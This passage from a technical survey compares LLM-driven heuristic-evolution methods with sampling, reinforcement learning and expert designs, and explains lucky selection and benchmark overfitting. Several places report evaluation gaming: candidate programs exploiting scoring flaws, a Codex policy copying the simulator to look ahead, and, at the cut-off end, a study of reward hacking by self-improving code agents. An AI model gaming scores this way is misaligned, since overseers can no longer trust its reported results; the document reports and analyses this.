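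Most of these wins could be luck. The winner led the runner-up by clearly more than the sum of their standard deviations in only five cases. In scheduling database transactions with GPT-5, for example, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve averaged 4,239 and 4,090, a difference of 149, but ShinkaEvolve's standard deviation was 338.

GEPA's advantage on the single-region cloud scheduler is the only one that stands out with both models. Its average cost was 99.1 with GPT-5 and 95.7 with Gemini, against 107.2 and 105.0 for the next-best framework. The availability of cheap machines varies a lot between recordings, so keeping programs that do well on different instances should help with this kind of task.

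The budgets were equal only in iterations. Over 100 iterations, OpenEvolve makes about 100 model calls and ShinkaEvolve about 220, while GEPA runs between 600 and 1,100 evaluations. A different budget could change the ranking. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) compared three search strategies on five tasks, using many combinations of run length and number of runs. On one task, the strategy that looked worst with a single run was the best with 40 runs.

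### Starting programs and hints

The starting program can matter as much as the search method. When Cheng and colleagues started the table-reordering search from a program that never reordered columns, the search stalled at poor heuristics. When they started from the best published algorithm, it found one three times as fast. But a strong starting program can restrict the search. For the cloud scheduler, starting from the greedy rule gave better results than starting from Uniform Progress, a stronger algorithm.

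Their solution is to start with three to five different programs. The table-reordering score never got above 0.74 when every island started with the same published algorithm, but it reached 0.7755 with a mixture of simple and advanced programs.

LEVI creates this mixture automatically by prompting a model for a series of programs, each different from the previous ones, and keeping even those that score badly. When Tanveer removed this step, the average score fell from 68.3 to 62.8 on transaction scheduling and from 50.2 to 42.3 on cloud scheduling, where the search made almost no progress beyond its starting program. Tanveer ran each version only three times, but the differences are much larger than the variation between runs.

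Hints can mislead a search or restart one that has stalled. In the Berkeley transaction-scheduling task, a hint about processing transactions in batches led the search towards worse designs. Without it, OpenEvolve found a greedy policy that was 30% faster. On two other tasks, searches with only general instructions stalled after 8 to 12 iterations, and specific hints then improved the results. For spreading work across chips, a hint to allocate copies in proportion to demand raised the score by 28%. For copying data between clouds, a hint to send the data along a shared tree of routes raised it by 48%. Cheng and colleagues therefore recommend starting without hints and adding them when progress stops.

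Those hints came from people who knew something about the problem, so the search method accounts for only part of the gains. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) shows how much this can affect a comparison. ShinkaEvolve's standard circle-packing prompt includes expert advice and the best known result. ShinkaEvolve matched its developers' published result in all three runs with that prompt, but in only one of three with a prompt that had little expert knowledge.

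Prompts also matter without any search. Pirazzini and Lange asked models for 200 independent programs to solve least-squares problems (fitting a linear formula to data). When the prompt included a basic starting program and little context, none of the 200 improved on it. With a better starting program and fuller instructions, the best of 200 was much faster than the standard methods.

### Does a strong model need this machinery?

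Zhu and colleagues argue that complicated search rules hold strong models back. Their alternative, SimpleEvol, has no population and no rules for choosing parents. At each step, the model reads the task and a short history, then writes one new heuristic. The loop tests it and adds the score, running time and any errors to the history. Every so often, the model condenses the history and the best heuristic so far into brief notes.

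They tested SimpleEvol and three older systems with ten language models. To compare the systems, they defined a handcraftedness index:

index = M + K + log₁₀(1 + Q)

M is the number of components that decide which program the model works on next, K is the number of kinds of model call, and Q is the total number of calls. They also rated each model's general ability on four benchmarks and fitted a line showing how much better the heuristics became as ability increased. A steeper line means that a system gains more from a stronger model. The two problems here are the travelling salesman problem and planning delivery routes for vehicles of limited capacity:

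| System | Handcraftedness | Slope, travelling salesman | Slope, delivery routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleEvol | 6.0 | 2.19 | 6.21 |
| FunSearch | 6.9 | 1.82 | 5.44 |
| Evolution of Heuristics | 8.9 | 1.51 | 3.66 |
| ReEvo | 9.1 | 0.82 | 2.08 |

The simpler systems gained more in both cases. SimpleEvol also had the best results with GPT-5 mini, one of the strongest models in the test. Its tours of 100 cities were 6.5% longer than the reference solutions, compared with 7.3% for FunSearch and 10.1% for ReEvo.

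The slopes are less convincing than they look, because Zhu and colleagues measure performance as 1 divided by the gap from the reference solution. A system that is better to begin with can therefore seem to make better use of a strong model. Suppose a stronger model halves the gap in two systems, from 10% to 5% in one and from 6% to 3% in the other. Performance rises from 10 to 20 in the first and from 16.7 to 33.3 in the second, so the second gets a steeper slope although both gaps shrank by the same proportion.

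SimpleEvol also keeps some structure that the index doesn't count as a component. When Zhu and colleagues stopped it from retaining the best heuristic, the gap on 50-city routes rose from 10.0% to 14.6%. Removing the summaries raised it to 13.2%. These tests used a weak model, GPT-4.1 nano, and a stronger one may depend less on this structure. The results still suggest that keeping the best heuristic and useful summaries helps even in a very simple loop.

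General coding agents need even fewer outside rules because they decide for themselves what to inspect and change. *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?* (2026) tested four of them on flow-shop scheduling, the problem of ordering jobs that pass through a series of machines. The agents' average gaps ranged from 0.45% to 1.08%, compared with 1.94% for ReEvo. An agent using the same DeepSeek model as ReEvo also did better than ReEvo, so the agents' advantage didn't come only from stronger models.

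### Search against independent sampling

A stricter test is whether any search beats writing many independent programs and keeping the best. Researchers often give both methods the same number of candidates, but a search usually uses far more tokens per candidate because its prompts include earlier programs.

*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) measured token use in 600 searches with GPT-5 mini. It tested OpenEvolve and two newer frameworks, EvoX and AdaEvolve, on three Berkeley tasks and two mathematical ones. A candidate from a search used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens on average, while an independent program used 4,000 to 6,000. The average ratio was 5.7, so a search with 200 candidates uses about as many tokens as 1,140 independent programs.

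The number of independent programs the loop tries can make a large difference. If each program has a 0.2% chance of reaching some target, there is a 33% chance that at least one of 200 programs will reach it. With 1,140 programs, the chance is about 90%.

After matching token use and removing programs that exploited flaws in the scoring, Oved and colleagues found that search beat independent sampling by 5% or less in 11 of the 15 combinations of framework and task, and was very slightly behind in one. In the other three, search won by 23% to 28%. These were all on the Heilbronn problem, where points must be placed so that the smallest triangle between any three is as large as possible. The researchers' explanation is that a good arrangement of points can be improved many times, while on the other tasks a fresh program is often nearly as good as a revised one.

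The comparison may understate the value of a long search, because at the largest budget it could cover, independent sampling had almost stopped improving while the searches were still getting better.

Xu and colleagues found a larger benefit from revision but not from an archive. They gave each method 600,000 tokens of Claude Sonnet 4.6, worth about four dollars, on each of 40 problems from programming contests. These are the average scores over three runs:

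| Method | Programs tested per problem | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Short attempts, each starting from scratch | 54 | 1,560 |
| FlashEvolve | 41 | 1,542 |
| One long chain of revisions | 36 | 1,458 |
| AIDE, a tree search that expands the best program | 47 | 1,429 |
| Independent programs | 96 | 1,426 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 27 | 1,402 |

Independent sampling tested the most programs but never revised one. ShinkaEvolve revised its programs but tested far fewer, because earlier programs from the archive took up almost half of each prompt. Even with twice the tokens, it scored 108 points below FlashEvolve. In a separate set of runs, OpenEvolve scored about 200 points below both FlashEvolve and the short attempts from scratch.

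The top two methods both revise a program a few times and then start another attempt. FlashEvolve usually starts again from its best program, but this gave no clear advantage over starting from scratch. Xu and colleagues used their own adaptations of the archive systems and gave them no starting program, so the results may not hold when an engineer has a good one.

Some experiments do favour search. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) compares evolution with prompting alone for writing rules that share out a mobile network's capacity. With 64 candidates per run, evolution kept improving, while prompting alone gained little after its first few programs. Matching the number of candidates meant that prompting used fewer tokens, but its progress had nearly stopped, so more samples might not have helped much.

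Pirazzini and Lange also gave each method the same number of programs. On one least-squares task, a single ShinkaEvolve run produced an algorithm 1.15 times as fast as the best of 200 independent programs. On the other task, the difference was small. Pirazzini and Lange conclude that the other well-prompted methods would probably have given similar results, even though Lange is one of ShinkaEvolve's developers.

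For an engineer with a strong model and a new problem, this evidence favours short rounds of revision with several fresh starts. An archive is worth adding if those attempts stall or keep producing the same kind of program.

### Can a better search replace a larger model?

LEVI uses an archive for a different reason: to make cheap models good enough. Small models tend to repeat common patterns, but the archive discards most of the near-copies, so about 90% of LEVI's calls go to small models, which make local changes. At intervals, or when progress stalls, LEVI gives a larger model good programs from several cells of the archive and asks it to write a different kind of program.

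Tanveer reports that LEVI had the best score on six of seven Berkeley tasks. The claim that it costs 3.3 to 6.7 times less comes from comparing the $4.50 it spent on most tasks with the $15 to $30 budgets of the published results. Transaction scheduling was an exception, where LEVI spent $12.50 against $20. Because the models, prompts and search method all differed, the comparison can't show how much the archive contributed.

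A second test gave all the frameworks the same small model, Qwen3-30B, and 750 successful evaluations. On transaction scheduling, LEVI averaged 67.6 over three runs, OpenEvolve 59.9 and GEPA 54.4. In a blog post about the same comparison, Tanveer gives LEVI's score as 64.9, still the highest. On cloud scheduling, LEVI came close to its best score after about 50 evaluations, while OpenEvolve needed more than 600 to get near that score. This is better evidence that the search method helps a small model, though it covers only two tasks.

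The larger model is worth paying for on some problems but not others. On transaction scheduling with a $0.50 budget, LEVI scored 67.4 without the larger model and 64.7 with it, because almost all the good programs belonged to one family and needed only small improvements. On spreading work across chips, the search without the larger model got stuck at 57.2, and the programs in its archive all had the same structure. With the larger model, it found new kinds of algorithm and reached 63.9.

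LEVI saves money by testing many candidates that are cheap to generate, which works only if the tests are also cheap to run. If each test takes hours, as in the detailed network simulations described earlier, a stronger model that needs fewer attempts may cost less overall.

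## How do the heuristics compare with reinforcement learning and expert designs?

An engineer who needs a controller or a scheduler mainly cares whether a heuristic beats what already exists, which may be a neural network trained with reinforcement learning or a rule that an expert spent years refining. Weng's Atari heuristics scored close to PPO, Google preferred AlphaEvolve's scheduling formula to a reinforcement learning solution, and agents' programs took first place in several AAArena games. Heuristics also do fairly well in broader comparisons, though the size of their advantage depends a lot on what they are compared with.

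### Thirteen flow-control tasks

A July 2026 study by Garnier and colleagues is one of the fairest comparisons with reinforcement learning. Coding agents wrote controllers for 13 simulated tasks, such as reducing the drag on a cylinder with small jets or calming the liquid in a moving tank. On each task, the researchers compared these controllers with the best policy from three reinforcement learning algorithms (PPO, SAC and TD3).

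Both sides had the same number of simulated steps. If an agent stopped a poor run early, the steps it had already used still counted. The agents also couldn't copy the simulator to look ahead, as Codex's Ant policy had done, so the step count includes all the simulation they used.

The heuristics scored higher on eight tasks, matched the best policy on two and scored lower on three. One of their best results was on turbulent flow through a three-dimensional channel, where the heuristic cut drag by almost 40% and reinforcement learning by about 30%.

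How the heuristics compare depends on the agent that wrote them. On the seven smaller tasks, the average normalised score was 1.13 for Codex with GPT-5.5, 0.98 for Fable 5, 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.50 for Gemini 3 Pro. Garnier and colleagues thank OpenAI, which makes Codex, for supporting the experiments.

### How one controller works

In one task, a thin film of liquid flows down a surface and forms waves, and a controller uses five jets to flatten them. Each jet has sensors upstream, but the score depends on the height of the film downstream. A wave takes time to travel from the sensors to the jet, so the controller acts too early if it reacts immediately.

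Codex's controller first summarises the shape of the flow that each jet's sensors measure:

σ = μ − 0.585s + 0.922κ − 0.228ℓ

A reading of 1 means undisturbed flow. μ is the average reading minus 1, s is the last reading minus the first, κ is how far the middle reading rises above the average of the two ends, and ℓ is the last reading minus 1. The controller then waits 11 steps before using σ to set the command for jet j:

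command = −0.348 × 0.95^(j−1) × σ + 0.026

It ignores commands smaller than 0.05. To avoid sudden changes, each new action is 16% of the new command plus 84% of the previous action, so a jet takes about four steps to get halfway to a steady command.

The controller reacts to a bump in the flow but not to an even rise with the same average. If the readings are 1.0, 1.2 and 1.0, σ is 0.251, and eleven steps later the command for the first jet is −0.061, which is large enough to use. If the same extra flow is spread evenly, so that every reading is 1.067, σ is only 0.051 and the command is 0.008, which is too small to use.

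Some of the controllers follow fixed schedules instead of responding to the flow. The one for mixing a fluid alternates between two wall movements every 42 steps, and the one for a vibrating object uses a schedule of 18 values. Like the memorised route in Montezuma's Revenge, these schedules could not correct for a disturbance. They do show that a controller can score well on some of the benchmark tasks without feedback.

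### Losses and transfer

Garnier and colleagues discuss only one of the three losses in detail. On the task of reducing a cylinder's drag with jets, the heuristic scored −0.124 and SAC scored 0.0005. When they extended the test from 80 steps to 400, the heuristic and SAC stayed stable throughout, but the PPO policy lost control soon after step 80.

Giving the agent measurements from the whole simulated flow around the cylinder made the result worse, and the best heuristic scored only −0.333. Garnier and colleagues suggest that the extra measurements gave the agent more possibilities to search through without helping it find a better rule.

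On a heat-convection task, the heuristics did almost as well with 144, 96 or 48 sensor values as with the original 192. With 12 values, both the heuristic and TD3 did much worse.

They also tested whether a controller still worked after a change in the task. Two of the tests compare the unchanged controller with the result of further search:

| Change to the task | Unchanged controller | After more search |
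|---|---|---|
| Cylinder flow at a Reynolds number of 250 instead of 100 | −0.618 | 0.243 |
| Convection with five times the Rayleigh number | 0.497 | 0.694 |

The Reynolds number measures how strongly a fluid's momentum outweighs its viscosity, and the Rayleigh number measures how strongly heating drives convection. The cylinder controller failed in the harder flow when used unchanged, but it was a useful program to start from.

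The film controller for ten jets uses the same formula as the one for five, with a few numbers changed. For example, the delay fell from 11 steps to 8, and the share of the previous action in each new action rose from 84% to 90%. After about 500 episodes of further search, the controller beat the best reinforcement learning policy for ten jets. An engineer can see exactly what changed, which would be much harder with a retrained neural network.

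### A coding agent against exhaustive search

Besides reinforcement learning, a much older alternative to a coding agent is to try every short program. *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (Gumin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on 14 simple games, including mowing a lawn, chasing a target and playing football.

All the programs had to use a small, purpose-built language with functions for distances, directions and the free space ahead. The exhaustive search tried programs in order of length, skipping redundant forms such as double negatives. It ran on a laptop without a language model. The coding agent was Codex with GPT-5.5. In a third method, agentic sketching, Codex wrote a program with a gap and the exhaustive search looked for the best code to fill it.

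Each method had 20 minutes per game. The scores are relative to the exhaustive search:

| Method | Average score | Policies tested per game |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent alone | 0.76 | 539 |
| Exhaustive search | 1.00 | 1,990,000 |
| Agentic sketching | 1.23 | 171,000 |

The exhaustive search beat the coding agent, Codex, in 11 games, tied in two and lost only in Pathfinding. In one game, a mouse presses a button to make pieces of cheese appear. The exhaustive search found a policy that Codex missed, in which the mouse keeps pressing until the map is full and then collects everything, avoiding repeated trips. When Gumin and colleagues showed Codex the better policies and asked why it had missed them, its answers usually cited a narrow view of the task and too little exploration.

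The conditions suited exhaustive search. The language was compact, and tests were so fast that two million ran in 20 minutes, which would be impossible in a slow fluid simulator. Codex also had far less time than in many of Weng's experiments. Still, if tests are this fast, an engineer should probably let ordinary search handle the details and use the agent for the overall structure.

Gumin and colleagues also trained PPO for 100 million frames per game, which took an average of 140 minutes. PPO had the highest average score, mostly because of two games, but agentic sketching did better than PPO in 10 of the 14 games and tied in one. In Dodgeball, for instance, PPO scored nothing, because an agent moving at random almost never picks up a ball, throws it and hits someone.

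The scoring put PPO at a disadvantage, however, because a policy's score was its worst result over 5 to 50 random seeds, while PPO learns to increase its average reward. In a game where a mouse avoids cats, PPO's worst result was 595, well below agentic sketching's 1,572, but PPO's average was 3,031. The programs are clearly more reliable in that game, but Gumin and colleagues don't report the programs' averages, so it's unclear whether they are also better on average.

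### Where code policies do badly

In one of the two games where PPO was far ahead, a player scores by pressing a button while avoiding cats. Both methods learned to circle the button, but the programs scored 24 against PPO's 157 because their language, unlike code in general, limited how often they could press it.

Long detours are a more basic problem for short rules. The best Pathfinding program has no map or memory and mostly heads for open space in roughly the right direction. This gets it out of narrow dead ends, but it can get stuck in wide ones and in mazes where the route leads away from the goal for a while. A program that had memory and searched for routes could handle these, but it would be longer and harder to find.

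Code also tends to lose where good control depends on many small, continuous adjustments, as in the cylinder with jets and the MuJoCo tasks where Gemini's controllers fell behind reinforcement learning. Even the cylinder heuristic uses a fitted weight for each sensor reading, so it is closer to a very small neural network than to the rules Codex wrote for Breakout. In the extreme case of recognising objects in photographs, Weng expects code alone to fail.

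### Ten computer-systems tasks

Cheng and colleagues also compared their searches on the ten tasks with designs by human experts. Each search result here is the best of six averages, one for each pairing of framework and model:

| Task | Human design | Best search average |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing network measurements | 0.822 | 0.954 |
| Copying data between clouds (cost) | 626 | 690 |
| Balancing a model's work across chips | 0.127 | 0.134 |
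| Assigning models to shared processors | 21.9 | 26.3 |
| Reordering tables | 0.692 | 0.729 |
| Scheduling transactions | 2,725 | 4,239 |
| Spot machines in one region (cost) | 101.7 | 95.7 |
| Spot machines in several regions (cost) | 92.3 | 79.5 |
| Coordinating language-model agents | 0.380 | 0.333 |
| Controlling network congestion | 69.0 | 115.2 |

Lower is better for the three costs, and higher is better for the rest. The searches were ahead on eight of the ten tasks. One task where they fell short was copying data between clouds cheaply. In these experiments, from December 2025, their best average cost was 10% higher than that of Cloudcast, a published human design.

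The other failure is in coordinating language-model agents, where all six averages are below the human result. Cheng and colleagues' summary lists a 7% improvement for this task, but scores varied a lot between runs, so the 7% may describe the best single program.

Several other figures differ between the text and the tables of the same paper:

| Task | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Spot machines, one region | 6% | Average saving over Uniform Progress, which fits the costs above |
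| | 35% | Largest saving on any one recording |
| | 7% and 16% | Average and largest saving in the summary, possibly from an earlier experiment |
| Spot machines, several regions | 17% | Saving over a version of Uniform Progress for several regions |
| | 26% | Saving over a single-region baseline |
| Balancing work across chips | 13 times | Speed compared with a company's private program |
| | 5 times | The same comparison, but the measured times support 13 |
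| Scheduling transactions in advance | 60% | Improvement over the published greedy method |
| | 34% | Improvement over an unnamed "strong baseline" |
| Reordering tables | 3 and 3.9 times | Speed compared with the published algorithm, with no explanation for the difference |

The two transaction figures may describe nearly the same result. The best average score is 56% higher than the human design's, which would make the schedule about 36% shorter if the score is inversely proportional to the time a schedule takes.

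The spot-machine figures are the most misleading. The introduction presents 35% as the saving from scheduling across several regions, but according to the case study, it is the best result on one recording in a single region. An engineer should expect a saving closer to 6%.

That 6% is still impressive, because Uniform Progress comes from an award-winning paper on this problem. Uniform Progress's weakness is that it uses every cheap machine that appears, even one that will vanish almost immediately. The evolved policy tracks how long cheap machines usually last, and when a deadline is near, it moves to a reliable machine and stays there until the cheap ones look stable. The 17% saving across regions is larger but less convincing, since no one had published a policy for that problem and Cheng and colleagues wrote the baseline themselves.

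### Balancing experts across chips

The thirteenfold speedup concerns mixture-of-experts language models, which contain many smaller networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Some experts are much busier than others, so the chips that hold the busy ones can become overloaded. A balancing program copies the busy experts and spreads the copies across the chips. It has to do this again whenever the pattern of use changes, so its speed matters.

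The AI company DeepSeek's open-source program, which sorts experts by load and places them one at a time on the least busy chip, took 693 milliseconds. A private program from another AI lab took 19.5 milliseconds. ShinkaEvolve's best program took 1.51 milliseconds and balanced the load equally well.

It is faster because it calculates all the positions at once. It numbers the experts from 0, starting with the busiest, and for P chips it places expert i with this rule:

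b = ⌊i / P⌋ and r = i mod P

chip = r if b is even, and P − 1 − r if b is odd

This produces the zigzag. Suppose there are four chips and eight experts with loads from 8 down to 1. The first four experts go to chips 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the next four go to chips 3, 2, 1 and 0, so every chip has a load of 9. Assigning both groups in the same chip order would give loads of 12, 10, 8 and 6.

The gain is in speed, not balance, and much of it comes from replacing a slow Python loop. The private program had already removed that loop, so it is the fairer comparison. The figure of 13 is also for a single program. ShinkaEvolve's average scores on this task were 0.118 and 0.120, below the human design's 0.127, so an engineer who ran the search once might not do as well.

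### Solutions the model already knew

The expert's solution may have been in the language model's training data. If the model then writes that solution, the search has saved the engineer from looking it up but has not discovered anything.

Database transactions are groups of operations that delay each other when they need the same data. A published scheduling method, Shortest Makespan First, starts with a random transaction, then repeatedly samples a few of the remaining ones and adds whichever lengthens the schedule least. OpenEvolve started from a random scheduler and arrived at the same method but could not beat it. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the model's training data included the paper describing the method.

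They then let the scheduler see a whole batch of transactions in advance, and the 60% improvement comes from this version of the problem. They knew of no published solution to this exact problem that the model could have copied. But the baseline was weaker, because Shortest Makespan First has to work quickly without knowing every operation, while the new program can compare every pair of transactions before it decides.

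In *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*, Gestrin and Seipp (2026) found a clearer case of memorisation. A planner looks for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, such as delivering a set of parcels. Its heuristic estimates how far each state is from the goal, so the planner can explore promising states first. The well-known FF heuristic makes this estimate by solving an easier version of the task in which facts never stop being true, so a truck that drives to the depot also remains where it was.

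Gestrin and Seipp evolved heuristics in C++ on 100 training tasks and tested them on 720 tasks from eight different domains. Some searches started from FF, and others from a "blind" heuristic that gives no guidance. They compared the results with 19 existing heuristics:

| Heuristic | Test tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Best evolved heuristic, from a blind start | 368 |
| Best expert design, the additive heuristic | 352 |
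| Best heuristic evolved from FF | 352 |
| FF | 350 |
| Counting the goals not yet met | 334 |
| Evolved heuristic with a new design | 333 |
| Another new design, with the highest training score | 306 |

The winning heuristic was a version of FF, although the model's prompt had not included FF. Gestrin and Seipp conclude that the models had memorised it. But the search also added a penalty when several actions in the easy plan change the same variable, since those actions might interfere with each other in the real task. It added another penalty for each unmet goal. This version solved 18 more tasks than FF.

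The novel designs did worse. One solved 333 tasks, one fewer than a heuristic that just counts unmet goals. So the evidence here is stronger for improving a known heuristic than for inventing a better one. The lead over the best expert design is only 16 tasks out of 720, and Gestrin and Seipp chose which heuristics to highlight partly based on their test results. They used the same simple search method for every heuristic, which puts some of the expert designs at a disadvantage, and the strongest planners combine several heuristics.

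### Programming contests

A live contest avoids some of these problems, because the task is new and the opponents are trying to win. AtCoder, a Japanese company, runs heuristic contests in which competitors write programs for problems such as routing or factory planning. No one knows the best possible answer, so the highest score wins.

*ALE-Bench* (2025) turns past AtCoder contests into a benchmark where an agent can test and revise its program as a human contestant would. According to Epoch AI's *ALE-Bench*, the benchmark has 40 problems and rates each program by where it would have ranked among the human entries. Newer models may have been trained on solutions to these old problems, so results from live contests are better evidence.

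The AI entrants improved quickly. Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* reports that the company's ALE-Agent came 21st among more than 1,000 people in May 2025. An OpenAI model came second in that year's world final. Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer known as Psyho, beat it by about 9.5%, according to Government Technology's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions* (2025).

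In December 2025, ALE-Agent won a regular four-hour contest against 804 people. Contestants had to plan purchases of machines that make apples and machines that make those machines. According to Sakana AI, the agent's program gave some value to machines that were not yet running, which helped it invest early. The program then improved its plan with simulated annealing, a method that makes random changes and sometimes accepts a worse plan to avoid getting stuck. Unlike the expected solution, it could rebuild large parts of the plan at once. The person who set the problem still thought that people had built better first plans, and credited the win to the huge number of ideas the agent had tried. The agent's rating across all its contests placed it only 66th among active users.

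By July 2026, the gap had reversed. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system easily won the heuristic final, even though the organisers had chosen a problem meant to suit people. Dębiak guessed that the human finalists would have needed at least a few more days to match its score. The rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) based the final ranking on new test inputs, so a program could not win by fitting the inputs used for the provisional scores.

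The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) quotes an OpenAI researcher describing the system as a model comparable to GPT-5.6, with a small amount of code that let it use more computation. The system had no internet access. Its win is the strongest evidence that AI can beat experts at writing heuristics under time pressure, but it doesn't show whether AI would beat experts who had months, as the designers of FF and Uniform Progress presumably did.

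### The cost of the model

Methods given equal time or equal simulation can still differ in cost. ALE-Agent made 4,773 calls to language models during the four-hour contest it won, at a total cost of about $1,300. In the flow-control study, only the heuristics needed a language model. On the film task alone, Codex processed about 21 million tokens, most of them text it had already read.

However, the bills are often small. Codex cost an average of $11.90 per flow-control task, and Gestrin and Seipp's searches cost about $16 to $33 each, though they ran 18 in their main experiment, so finding the best heuristic cost more than a single search. People's time is harder to count, and Cheng and colleagues leave out the time spent preparing the prompts and evaluators, which was usually between a few hours and a few days per task.

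Beating a mature expert design can take far more resources. In *Introducing the World's Strongest Sokoban Solver*, Healey (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 and about 430 subagents to write a program for Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The work took 14 days, model use worth about $3,500 and 15,000 processor-hours, and Healey directed the agents throughout.

With ten minutes per level, the program solved 10 more levels than Festival, a leading solver, on a set of 3,272, and 18 more on a set of 10,043. The margins are small because Festival already solved nearly all the levels. The program was also about 3.2 times as fast on the levels that other solvers could handle, and it solved 24 that no program had solved before.

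## Why can the score rise when the heuristic has not improved?

A loop that tests many candidates and keeps the best will usually show a rising score even if they are all equally good, because some do well by chance. In this case, called lucky selection, the winner's lead doesn't come from its code and tends to disappear in a new test. The score can also rise because the agent overfits to the benchmark by writing rules that suit only the instances in it. These rules do cause the higher score, but the advantage doesn't carry over to new instances, where the rules may even do worse than the starting program.

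### The luckiest of 100 candidates

Suppose a loop tests 100 equally good candidates, each with a true average of 100 points per episode and a standard deviation of 10 points. The loop runs each candidate for four episodes, so the standard error of its measured average is 10/√4 = 5 points.

Suppose 100 candidates all have a true average score of 100, and testing each on four episodes gives a standard error of 5 points. The highest of 100 independent values from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the top candidate's measured average will be about 112.5, which is 12.5 points too high. Testing each candidate on 100 episodes reduces the standard error to 1 point and the excess to about 2.5 points, but it takes 10,000 episodes instead of 400. The number of candidates matters less. With four episodes each, the excess is about 7.7 points for 10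 candidates and 16.2 for 1,000.

This calculation assumes that the candidates' errors are independent and that their averages follow a normal distribution. If the candidates run on the same random seeds, they share some of their luck. With a correlation of 0.8 between their errors, the excess falls from 12.5 to about 5.6 points. An average of four episodes may also be far from normally distributed. In a game that occasionally gives a huge score, the luckiest candidate's score could exceed its true average by much more than calculated here.

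Real candidates differ in quality, so picking the best scorer still helps. If their true averages have a standard deviation of τ and the standard error is s, then under the same assumptions

real share of the winner's lead = τ² / (τ² + s²)

When τ and s are both 5, the winner appears to be about 17.7 points better than the average candidate, but the true difference is about 8.9. With 100 episodes per candidate, it appears to be 12.8 points better, and the true difference is 12.3.

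An inflated score can also make the search reject better candidates. Suppose the current champion has a recorded score of 112.5 but a true average of 100, and the next candidate has a true average of 105. Over four episodes, the candidate has about a 7% chance of beating the recorded score. If the loop also reruns the champion for four new episodes and compares the new averages, the candidate scores higher about 76% of the time.

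Fixing the random seeds makes the score repeatable, but four fixed episodes are still a small sample of what the heuristic could face. A candidate that happens to suit those four gets the same high score every time, so rerunning it can't show that the score was lucky. Later revisions can then build on whatever suited those episodes, so that the heuristic gradually overfits to them.

### Rules that suit only their own instances

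Sim and colleagues found how easily this can happen when they tried to improve FunSearch's rule for the standard bin-packing datasets. They gave a tuning program 5,000 evaluations to find better numbers for the rule, using five instances from the distribution on which FunSearch had evolved it. The new numbers made the rule worse on all four standard datasets:

| Excess bins | Smallest dataset | Second | Third | Largest |
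|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 5.30% | 4.19% | 3.11% | 2.47% |
| Retuned rule | 5.71% | 6.06% | 5.54% | 5.16% |
| Best-fit | 5.81% | 6.06% | 5.37% | 4.94% |

The tuning probably favoured numbers that suited those five instances. On the two largest datasets, where the heuristic had clearly beaten best-fit, the tuning made it slightly worse than best-fit.

Sim and colleagues also searched for instances on which a particular heuristic used fewer bins than any other. They found 100 such instances for nine of the ten heuristics. One of the nine was FunSearch's Weibull rule, which had come last on all twelve datasets in their main test, with an average excess of 113% against 5.85% for best-fit. Almost any rule can therefore look best if someone chooses the right instances.

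A test on new instances can still be too narrow if they all come from the same distribution. Another FunSearch rule generalised best across the instances that Sim and colleagues had created, which all had item sizes between 20 and 100, like the ones FunSearch had used to evolve the rule. But it ranked in the bottom half on the twelve datasets. In this wider test, the rule evolved from code alone also ranked ahead of the one evolved from code and written descriptions, reversing a result from the original *Evolution of Heuristics* experiments.

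The cloud scheduler that Cheng and colleagues evolved on a single pattern of spot-machine availability, described earlier, failed to generalise in the same way.

### How repeated use wears out a validation set

The usual defence is to choose between candidates using a validation set, which is a separate group of instances. This works well at first, but each time the loop acts on a validation score, a little information about those instances enters the next candidate.

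*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an extreme case from machine-learning competitions. Suppose the hidden test has 4,000 yes-or-no questions, and a contestant submits 400 sets of random answers. The best set will score about 52% by luck. The contestant can do better by submitting, for each question, the majority answer among the sets that scored above 50%. This scores about 57% on the test, but it would still get only half of any new questions right. With k submissions and n test cases, this inflation grows roughly in proportion to √(k/n).

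A heuristic loop does something similar, though it isn't designed to, when it combines parts of programs that scored well on the same instances.

Blum and Hardt's remedy is a leaderboard that announces a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by more than a fixed step. Otherwise, it repeats the old score, so small differences reveal almost nothing. They proved that the error in the announced best score grows at most in proportion to

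(ln(kn) / n)^(1/3)

With 1,000 test cases, going from 100 to 10,000 submissions raises this limit by only about 12%, while √(k/n) grows tenfold. However, the leaderboard does not record real improvements smaller than the step.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) developed a different method in *The Reusable Holdout*. It compares each candidate's average on the training instances with its average on a hidden set. If the two are close, the method returns the training average, which reveals very little about the hidden set. If they are far apart, it returns the hidden-set average with random noise added and uses up part of a fixed budget.

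Suppose the threshold is 3 points. A candidate that scores 84 in training and 83 on the hidden set would usually get 84 back. One that scores 91 and 82 would get roughly 82, which would show that the gain was false. The comparison also includes noise, which hides the exact threshold. When the budget runs out, the engineer needs a new hidden set.

Dwork and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 variables with no relation to the outcome. When the selection procedure reused an ordinary hidden set, a classifier that used 500 of the variables scored 63% on that set, although its true accuracy was 50%. With their method, the reported accuracy stayed near 50%.

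Both guarantees assume that the loop gets no information about the hidden instances except the numbers these methods return. They no longer hold if the agent also sees traces or separate scores for those instances. They also assume that the hidden instances come from the conditions the heuristic will face, so they don't cover a change in the workload.

### How often do gains fail to carry over?

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a 2026 study by researchers at the company Weco AI, measured this on two benchmarks. Three models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5) revised programs for 100 steps using a public score, and the researchers then calculated a private score. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, reprint the study with its full methods:

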